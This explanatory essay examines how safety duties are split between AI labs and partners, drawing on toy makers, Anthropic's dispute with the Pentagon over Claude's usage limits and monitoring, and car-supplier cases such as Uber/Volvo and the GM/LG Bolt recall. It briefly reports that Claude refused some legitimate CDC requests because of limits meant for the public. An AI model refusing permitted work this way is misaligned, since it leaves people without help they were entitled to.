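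The main published safeguard is an age limit. A person familiar with the collaboration said in June 2025 that the first product would be for people aged 13 or older (The Star's *AI toys and games?* (2025)). Mattel and OpenAI had hoped to announce the product that year. In December, Mattel said it had nothing planned for the holiday season and the first product would be for "older customers and families", noting that OpenAI's API supports only users aged 13 or older (Axios' *Scoop* (2025)). Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) urged Mattel to make the delay permanent.

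The word "families" is awkward here because many families include children under 13. In January 2026, Padilla wrote to both chief executives to ask whether it meant that children and adults would use the products together, whether any product would act as a friend or companion, and what testing the companies planned. An age limit on a card game is hard to enforce at home, so the product would need to be safe for younger children even if the box gave a higher minimum age.

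Mattel and OpenAI have not announced a product or a cancellation since. Ynon Kreiz, who led Mattel when it made the deal, left for Paramount in October 2026, and Roger Lynch succeeded him (Zahn (2026), in *It's Official*). Mattel has avoided a failure like Kumma's by being cautious, but the companies have not yet had to do the harder work of supervising a toy that people use.

### What lawsuits and usage policies can do

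Courts usually become involved only after somebody has been hurt. Garcia's case settled nearly two years after her son's death. Before anyone is hurt, the law protects children mainly by making companies afraid of having to pay damages. Liability can extend to a supplier that never dealt with the family, so a lab that may be liable for a partner's product has a reason to ask questions before agreeing to supply it.

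A lawsuit can also force companies to hand over documents and explain their decisions under oath, which is its greatest advantage over a lab's own enforcement. A secret settlement denies much of this benefit to everyone except the parties. The families had every right to settle, and they may have received money and avoided a painful trial, but other parents learned little about how the companies had divided responsibility for safety.

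Lawsuits would be a particularly poor remedy for a family that had bought a Kumma bear. An upsetting conversation may do harm that a court cannot easily value. The maker is in Singapore and may not have much money. To sue OpenAI instead, the family would have to show which model produced the words, and the bear's owner can change the model. Lawsuits can also hurt a supplier if it has to spend years defending a product it had little power to change.

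OpenAI could suspend FoloToy without proving that its teddy bear, Kumma, had injured anyone, and a suspension can stop every bear using OpenAI's models at once. OpenAI could also have asked what FoloToy was making and tested the toy before granting access. A developer who puts a chatbot in a teddy bear presumably expects children to talk to it. Because OpenAI ran the model, it also had a better opportunity to notice problems than Google has with Siri. Yet it suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group had tested the toy and published the results.

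Checking every developer would be expensive, but OpenAI could reserve its closest scrutiny for products obviously meant for children, which would be a small share of the total. The checks would have to cover who is behind a new account, or a suspended company could apply again.

Families have no right to demand that a lab suspend a toy or explain a suspension. If a lab cuts off a toy bear, parents may find that the expensive bear no longer talks and that their child misses it. Something similar happened with Moxie, an $800 companion robot, when its maker ran out of funding. Small developers may also lose their business without any independent appeal, while a lab might hesitate to cut off a partner as valuable as Mattel.

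Lawsuits and usage policies don't require anyone outside the companies to examine a toy before it goes on sale. Padilla asked Mattel and OpenAI whether regulators could do so. He also introduced a bill, SB 867, that would ban the sale and development of toys with AI chatbots in California for four years while the state worked out safeguards. Such a ban would have covered Kumma, whichever model it used, and Curio's rocket, which refused most of the dangerous questions.

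## Anthropic, Palantir and the Pentagon: whose rules of use apply

Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, largely through other companies. It relied on contracts to keep Claude out of two kinds of work, and it could not cut off military users the way OpenAI, which ran the model behind a toy, could cut off the toy's maker. In early 2026 the Department demanded that Anthropic drop those limits. Anthropic refused, and the Department excluded the company from its supply chain.

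### How Anthropic's rules reached the military

In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with AWS and Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Anthropic supplied its model, Claude, Palantir built Claude into its software, and AWS provided cloud servers approved for classified work. The military has used Claude mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders identify targets, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026).

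Much of what is known about the arrangement comes from the lawsuit that followed, particularly the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic a direct agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Defence contractors continued to sell products containing Claude, or made with its help, to the government.

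Anthropic's usage policy lists things that users promise not to do with Claude. The companies whose platforms the Department used agreed to a special version of this policy, which allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

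Such a rule binds the final user only if each company puts it into its contract with the next. If the Department broke a rule that it had accepted only in a contract with Palantir, Anthropic's natural complaint would be against Palantir, which might not want to confront an important customer. The direct agreement of July 2025 gave Anthropic a contract with the Department itself, but that contract did not necessarily cover the copies of Claude inside other companies' products.

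### What Anthropic could see and switch off

The court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Department used the model.

Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The monitoring software on Claude Gov only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. Once a model is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

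Anthropic doesn't decide when a new version of Claude goes into use. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each version first, partly by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with people's. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't supervise the tests. It also can't quietly make a small update, because changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one.

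Most of these details come from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in making his employer look harmless. But the government offered no evidence against his account of Anthropic's access, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing.

Anthropic's remaining influence came from training. A model trained to refuse certain requests will also refuse them on a classified network, without any action by the lab. Something similar happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency was doing legitimate work with the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts because of limits meant for the general public. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and there is no sign that the agency suspected malice.

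### The demand for "any lawful use"

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, an internal platform (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models*, 2026). It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

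Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible, but an officer would understandably not want to call the company for permission during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in military operations.

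On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a later appeal ruling at length, describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that this created "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that he did not object to the use.

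It is unclear from the court's account whether the Anthropic executive who asked about the operation was worried about its legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Asking was reasonable either way, because Anthropic couldn't read the prompts and depended on contractors, the Department or the press to learn whether anyone was breaking its policy. The Department's reaction may well discourage labs from asking such questions.

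On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The Department had made this demand of Anthropic months earlier, so the Venezuelan operation can't have prompted it, but the operation probably made the negotiations harder.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Urwin (2026) notes in *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here’s Why* that the supply-chain risk label had previously been reserved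 for companies from adversarial countries, such as China's Huawei. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Claude as both too risky to keep and too important to lose.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do".

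### The ban and the two court cases

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology on 27 February, about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both men gave the military up to six months to stop using Claude, so it kept relying on a supplier that its leaders had called a danger. The Washington Examiner cites a Washington Post report that Claude helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war.

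Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged the determination in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

The California case concerned section 3252, a procurement law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had failed to give it a hearing first.

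The government's changing explanations weakened its case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk from new versions, and the government eventually conceded that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. Lin also noted that agencies had kept working with Anthropic, including on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. She thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

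The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war, MeriTalk reported. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one.

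The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade group, explains that the majority gave these words their plain dictionary meanings, reading "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange or control and "deny" as to decline to grant. Anthropic's motives therefore didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that neighbouring words in the law, such as "sabotage", limited it to deceptive and subversive acts, and that Congress had not meant it for "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

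The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but the two courts considered different parts of Anthropic's control. Lin focused on the installed model, which Anthropic could not alter. The majority in Washington focused on the next model, which Anthropic decides how to train and which the Department will need because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

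The majority had a point, because an army that wants up-to-date models depends on what the lab chooses to teach them. Lin answered that the Department tests every new version and decides when to install it. Government lawyers thought this was too little protection and told her in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani (2026), in *Judge*). They may be right, but the same is true of every other lab's models, so it is a better argument for more testing than for excluding one lab, unless that lab is more likely than the others to interfere. Anthropic would not give up its limits, but it had stated them openly for about two years, during which the Department gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

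The courts also disagreed about free speech. The appeals court concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation. The ultimatum supports this, since Hegseth tied the threat to that term. But in his announcement three days later, he also attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael complained in his memorandum of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", so Lin had good grounds to think the Department was also reacting to Anthropic's criticism.

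The designation under the 2018 law still stands, so officials could keep calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk after losing in August. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Hegseth did so after the September ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling against the other designation remained in effect in late September, though Axios had reported that the government was expected to appeal.

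### Should a supplier decide?

The Pentagon's position is that elected officials and the law should determine what the military may do. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs an AI lab. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) stresses the "operational uncertainty" created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries that "mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary and that a commander can't plan around how a company will later interpret the term.

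Anthropic argues that a model's maker knows where the model fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess the Department's operational expertise. He thought that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

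The argument that Claude is not reliable enough is strongest for weapons, where a mistake can kill people and the lab has tested the model extensively. It would no longer apply if a later Claude became reliable enough. The case against mass surveillance is partly political. Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That may well be true, but a lab has no special authority to decide how the law should change. It can still refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong, as other companies do.

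Nobody in the case disputed that the Department could choose another lab. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Department's systems. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Lin agreed that the Department was free to do so.

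The Department replied that this would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a real difficulty with long supply chains, because even if the Department stopped buying Claude directly, it could still receive the model inside Palantir's software or another contractor's product. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors.

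For example, the Department could have told its main contractors to keep Claude out of particular systems, but it would have had to find out where they were using the model. The appeals court held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of such an inquiry. But the exclusion therefore also covers uses of Claude that may have had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance.

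Henderson worried that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. If she is right, a lab can still refuse a military use, but it may lose much of its business with contractors as a result.

### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "any lawful use" language that Anthropic had refused. Yet Urwin reports that OpenAI listed prohibited uses much like Anthropic's: mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit scoring.

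OpenAI said it could protect these limits better by providing its models through the cloud, keeping "full discretion over our safety stack", and involving its own security-cleared staff, rather than relying mainly on a usage policy. The safety stack presumably includes the filters and monitoring around the model. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that "Deployment architecture matters more than contract language". She said the Department could not build the models directly into weapons or sensors because it would reach them only through a cloud API.

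If this is accurate, OpenAI has considerably more practical control than Anthropic had. Its staff might notice a forbidden use, and it could change a filter without training a new model. The Pentagon would have excluded a lab that could not interfere with a running model in favour of one that perhaps can. The contract may limit how OpenAI uses that power, or the Department may trust OpenAI more.

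It is unclear what happens when OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. "Full discretion" suggests OpenAI can keep the filter, while "any lawful use" suggests the Department can insist that OpenAI remove it. The cloud connection is a weaker barrier than Mulligan implied, because it keeps the model out of the weapon, but another program could still pass the model's answer to the weapon.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, but Altman also admitted that the deal had been rushed. Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's claims about its safeguards because the work is classified.

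### The companies that had built on Claude

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February threatened companies far outside the weapons business. It literally meant that a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer its customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for this part of the order, but contractors had to decide what to do before then.

Many defence contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic about the measures. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, moved to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members faced "a compliance crisis" because they had already built work done with Claude into their products and had no clear guidance on what to remove.

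In early March the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to all its contracts with the defence industry. To replace Claude, a contractor has to rewrite instructions designed for it and repeat its tests, since another model will make different mistakes. For classified work, the Department may also have to approve the replacement. It is unclear how much of the Maven system Palantir has had to rebuild.

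Lin's injunction gave some of these companies a reprieve. Urwin reported in March that the government had cancelled its contract with Anthropic, but government lawyers later told Lin that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her injunction. In a lawsuit where it had to show harm, Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

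The surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's original order. According to MeriTalk, it stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, so they may still use Claude for other customers. The two kinds of work can be hard to separate, especially if the same engineers write code for both. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, Law360).

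These companies had to pay for much of the disruption, though they had neither written Anthropic's policy nor refused the Pentagon's terms. A contractor can reduce this risk by keeping a second lab's model ready, but it then has to test and maintain its product with both models.

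## Car makers and their suppliers: Tesla and Mobileye, Uber and Volvo, GM and LG

The defence contractors that had built on Claude depended on a model they could neither make nor repair. Car makers have been in a similar position for much longer. They buy brakes, batteries and software from other companies and sell the finished car under their own name, and regulators have had decades to work out who must act when a part fails.

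In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car makers and can require them to recall cars and report crashes.

### Mobileye's warning about Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over if necessary. Tesla released it in late 2015, using parts from several suppliers. Electronic Design describes a Bosch radar and a camera that sent images to a processing unit from Mobileye, an Israeli company that sold similar technology to nearly two dozen car makers. Mobileye's chip, the EyeQ3, helped the car detect other vehicles and lane markings. Tesla decided when drivers could switch Autopilot on and how soon the car would warn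 them if they let go of the wheel.

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the road in front of him. Neither Brown nor the car braked. His Tesla went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, and the impact tore off the roof and killed him.

Mobileye announced in July that it would not supply Tesla with anything beyond the EyeQ3. *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech* (Korosec, 2016) reported that it was unclear which company had ended the relationship. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Mobileye's need to support hundreds of models from older car makers was slowing its engineering. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, talked about safety and his company's reputation, but did not mention the crash.

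By September the companies were quarrelling openly. Shashua told Reuters that Tesla had been "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla replied that Mobileye had started disparaging Autopilot only after learning that Tesla was developing its own vision system, according to Fortune's *Tesla Responds in Spat With Former Partner Mobileye* (2016). In the full statement, which appears in Electrek's *Tesla responds to Mobileye’s comments on Autopilot*, Tesla accused Mobileye of demanding retroactive price rises and limits on Tesla's use of its own camera data in exchange for continuing to supply the chip.

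Mobileye answered in a securities filing on 16 September that it had raised concerns about hands-free driving as early as May 2015, months before Autopilot's release, and that Musk had later confirmed to Shashua in person that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla then released a version that worked hands-free. Tesla called Mobileye's account inaccurate, according to Krisher's *Software co.: We warned Tesla about hands-free Autopilot use* (2016). Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016) reports that Reuters could not verify that the exchanges took place and that Mobileye declined to provide further evidence.

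Mobileye's version is somewhat credible because a company risks legal penalties if it lies in a securities filing. But Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) points out that Mobileye did not deny using its chip supply as a threat. Both accounts may be largely true. Mobileye could have worried about hands-free driving for a year and still have ended the partnership only when it was about to lose Tesla as a customer anyway. Whatever its objections, it kept supplying chips for Autopilot in the months between the release and the crash.

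The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) supports the concern about hands-free driving, though it doesn't settle what Musk promised. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's last trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed a warning seven times, and six of those warnings escalated to a chime. Each time, Brown apparently touched the wheel long enough to clear the warning and then let go again.

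Above 45 miles per hour, Autopilot waited one to five minutes before giving its first warning. A United Nations regulation due to take effect in 2018 set the limit at 15 seconds. The NTSB also doubted that a steering wheel sensor was the right way to check on a driver, because someone can hold the wheel without looking at the road.

Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use the steering feature only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The car loosely enforced the first instruction and did not enforce the second, so Brown could use Autopilot on a road where trucks turned across the traffic. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to Brown's inattention. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the system let him stop paying attention for long periods.

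NHTSA also investigated and closed its case without finding a defect. None of the companies it questioned had designed their automatic braking to respond to a vehicle crossing the road, so a rival's system would probably not have saved Brown either. This made the driver's attention more important, and that attention depended on Tesla's rules.

Mobileye had no say over those rules. It claimed to have made "substantial efforts" after the release to take more control of the project, but it could only refuse to sell Tesla the next chip, which didn't affect the cars already on the road. Tesla changed the rules itself in September 2016, with an update that temporarily locked drivers out of Autopilot if they ignored its warnings. Musk said the update would probably have prevented Brown's death. It still allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel for up to three minutes when following another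 car at highway speed.

OpenAI was in a similar position when it reportedly urged Microsoft to move slowly with Bing's chatbot. A supplier that wants to do more than give warnings needs a contractual right to approve the features that rely on its part. It should negotiate this right early, while the customer can still choose another design and the supplier can still withdraw without losing much.

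A lab that hosts its own model has more control over it than Mobileye had over its chips. Mobileye could not switch off the chips in cars that Tesla had sold, whereas OpenAI cut off a toy maker within days. But Mobileye could find out how its product was being used more easily than many labs can. Anyone who drove a Tesla for an afternoon could see that it permitted hands-free driving, while Anthropic could not learn how the Pentagon was using Claude on a classified network unless somebody told it.

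### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which used radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system.

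The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from data that Uber provided.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay still |
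| 4.2 | 44.8 | The system classifies her as a vehicle, again standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | It predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | It predicts that the "bicycle" will travel along the next lane |
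| 1.5 | 43.8 | She becomes an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | She is a bicycle fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after | 37 | Vasquez brakes |

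The sensors had therefore detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before the system recognised an emergency. The delay arose partly because the system discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object. Without those positions, it couldn't tell that she was steadily crossing the road. It assumed that she was standing still or, once a vehicle or bicycle classification had lasted a moment, that she would follow the lane as traffic normally does.

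Uber had also not designed the system to expect people to cross a road away from a crosswalk. It had less excuse for this, because its operators often met such pedestrians and it used motorised dummies to train them for these encounters. By then, Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times.

Uber added the one-second delay because an experimental system raises false alarms, and braking hard for something that isn't there can be dangerous. During the delay, the system checked whether the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert her. Afterwards, it braked as hard as Uber allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

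Vasquez was therefore the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving slowly towards the spot could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that Vasquez would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact if she had been watching the road.

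Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. A few months earlier it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had no safety division, and it seldom checked the recordings from the cameras facing the operators, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

### Volvo's emergency brakes

The car had another safeguard, standard Volvo equipment that warned the driver of an imminent collision, including one with a pedestrian or cyclist, and braked automatically if the driver did not respond. It worked when a person was driving but turned off whenever Uber's system took over.

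Uber chose this design, and Volvo made it possible. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each might cause false readings in the other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

After the crash, Volvo simulated what its equipment would have done in 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, with slightly different walking speeds and angles. The equipment would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear even if the driver did nothing. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

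Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 to 44 miles per hour, at the limit of the speeds Volvo had designed its pedestrian detection for. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the conditions on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a motorised dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Volvo's exact figures may be optimistic, but its brakes would very likely have done better than Uber's system, which barely slowed the car.

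The incompatibility could also be fixed. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency, and the companies had agreed when each system would take priority. Uber had also removed the one-second delay, put a second operator back in the car and cut the car's maximum speed to 25 miles per hour.

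The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It also faulted Uber for turning off Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities".

In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and nobody prosecuted Volvo. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, so no civil trial examined how the companies had divided responsibility for the brakes. The NTSB could question both companies but had no power to punish them, and federal law bars the use of its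 reports in lawsuits for damages.

Vasquez behaved badly, but she also had the least control over the design. She had not chosen to work alone, suppress the braking or disconnect Volvo's equipment. Thompson's advice to describe a failure narrowly helps here, because it separates her failure to watch the road from Uber's failure to replace a safeguard it had removed.

The NTSB reasonably attributed that second failure to Uber, which designed the replacement and ran the tests. But Uber needed Volvo's cooperation to turn off the automatic braking, and Volvo could have asked what would replace it. Before one company disables another's safeguard, one of them should have to show that the remaining protection is at least as good. The same requirement should apply to a company that fine-tunes a lab's model or replaces its filters.

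Uber knew that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off, because it was a separate system that was either on or off. But a company that fine-tunes a model may weaken the model's safeguards without realising it.

Volvo could also replay the crash because everybody agreed on what counted as success. Engineers with a chatbot's logs can replay a conversation and compare the original model's replies with those of a safer one, but they can't reproduce how the user would have reacted. No simulation could have shown whether Sewell Setzer would have lived if a Character.AI character had answered him differently.

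### The Chevrolet Bolt recall

General Motors (GM) bought the batteries for its electric Chevrolet Bolt from the South Korean group LG. In rare cases, a battery had two manufacturing defects and could catch fire. GM first recalled about 69,000 Bolts in November 2020 and used software to limit charging and, later, to check for signs of a faulty battery. Some cars with the software fix still caught fire.

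On 20 August 2021 GM added about 73,000 newer Bolts to its recall and promised to replace the battery modules in all of them, according to Fortune (2021). GM had originally traced the problem to one LG factory in South Korea, but its investigation found that batteries from other sites could have the same defects. The recall eventually covered every Bolt GM had made, about 143,000 cars, according to Transport Topics' *GM Gets LG to Cover $1.9 Billion in Bolt EV Recall Costs*.

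GM could not refer owners to LG over the defective batteries. Under federal vehicle safety law, a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect in its cars must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a free remedy. The law treats a defect in a part that came with the new car as a defect in the car itself, and the car maker as the part's manufacturer.

The law leaves the companies to settle between themselves who ultimately pays for a recall. GM said in August 2021 that it would seek reimbursement from LG. On 12 October, General Motors (2021) announced an agreement with LG Electronics that would offset $1.9 billion of the $2.0 billion GM had set aside for the recalls.

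Owners did not have to wait for GM and LG to settle their argument over $2 billion, because GM's duty to carry out the recall was separate from the question of who would pay for it. GM's recall report to NHTSA shows that it told dealers about the expanded recall on 20 August, began sending owners interim letters on 10 September, and began notifying them of an available remedy on 7 October, five days before it announced the deal with LG.

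But GM still depended on LG for the replacement parts, and LG first had to correct its manufacturing process. In the meantime, GM could only tell owners to limit charging, park outside and avoid charging indoors overnight. Its failed software fix also suggests that GM, though legally responsible for the repair, did not at first understand the fault well enough to work around it.

The arrangement also suited GM and LG unusually well. GM could afford to start a $2 billion recall before it knew how much it would get back, and LG could afford to reimburse it and presumably wanted to keep selling it batteries. FoloToy, the small company that makes the Kumma bear, could not have paid for a comparable recall. If the law placed the whole duty on the seller of an AI product, some sellers would go bankrupt before repairing anything.

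When a supplier sells the same defective part to several car makers, American regulations require the supplier to report the defect to NHTSA and each car maker to report on its own vehicles. A lab whose model runs inside hundreds of products is in a similar position to that supplier, and no single customer could be expected to know that the others' products have the same fault.

A faulty AI model would be easier to recall than a car battery in one respect, because a lab that hosts the model can replace it remotely for every user at once. In other respects, a recall would be harder. Replacing a battery module does not change the brakes or steering, but retraining a model may change its answers in tasks unrelated to the fault, so every partner has to test its product again. Car makers also know how many cars they have built and can usually find the owners through registration records, while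 nobody keeps such records for copies of a model's weights.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what counts as a defect. Everyone agrees that a parked car should not catch fire, but people disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss suicide with an unhappy adult, or whether a model that refuses some military requests is faulty or working as intended.

### Crash reports from both companies

NHTSA cannot order a recall for a fault it does not know about. After the Williston crash, the NTSB found that only Tesla could retrieve the data stored in its car, so investigators could not analyse it independently. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require makers of cars with automated controls to report those cars' crashes and the number of miles driven with the controls on.

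NHTSA adopted part of this advice in June 2021, when it issued a standing general order on crash reporting. The order applied to manufacturers and operators, and covered driver assistance such as Autopilot and cars that drive themselves. If one of these systems had been on within 30 seconds of a serious crash, the company had to report the crash within a day of learning about it.

The order covered both kinds of company because they learn about crashes in different ways. An operator hears from its staff and passengers, while the company that developed the software may have the sensor data, and either may miss something. A car maker whose vehicles transmit data automatically will learn of many more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so it will file more reports and may look more dangerous than it is.

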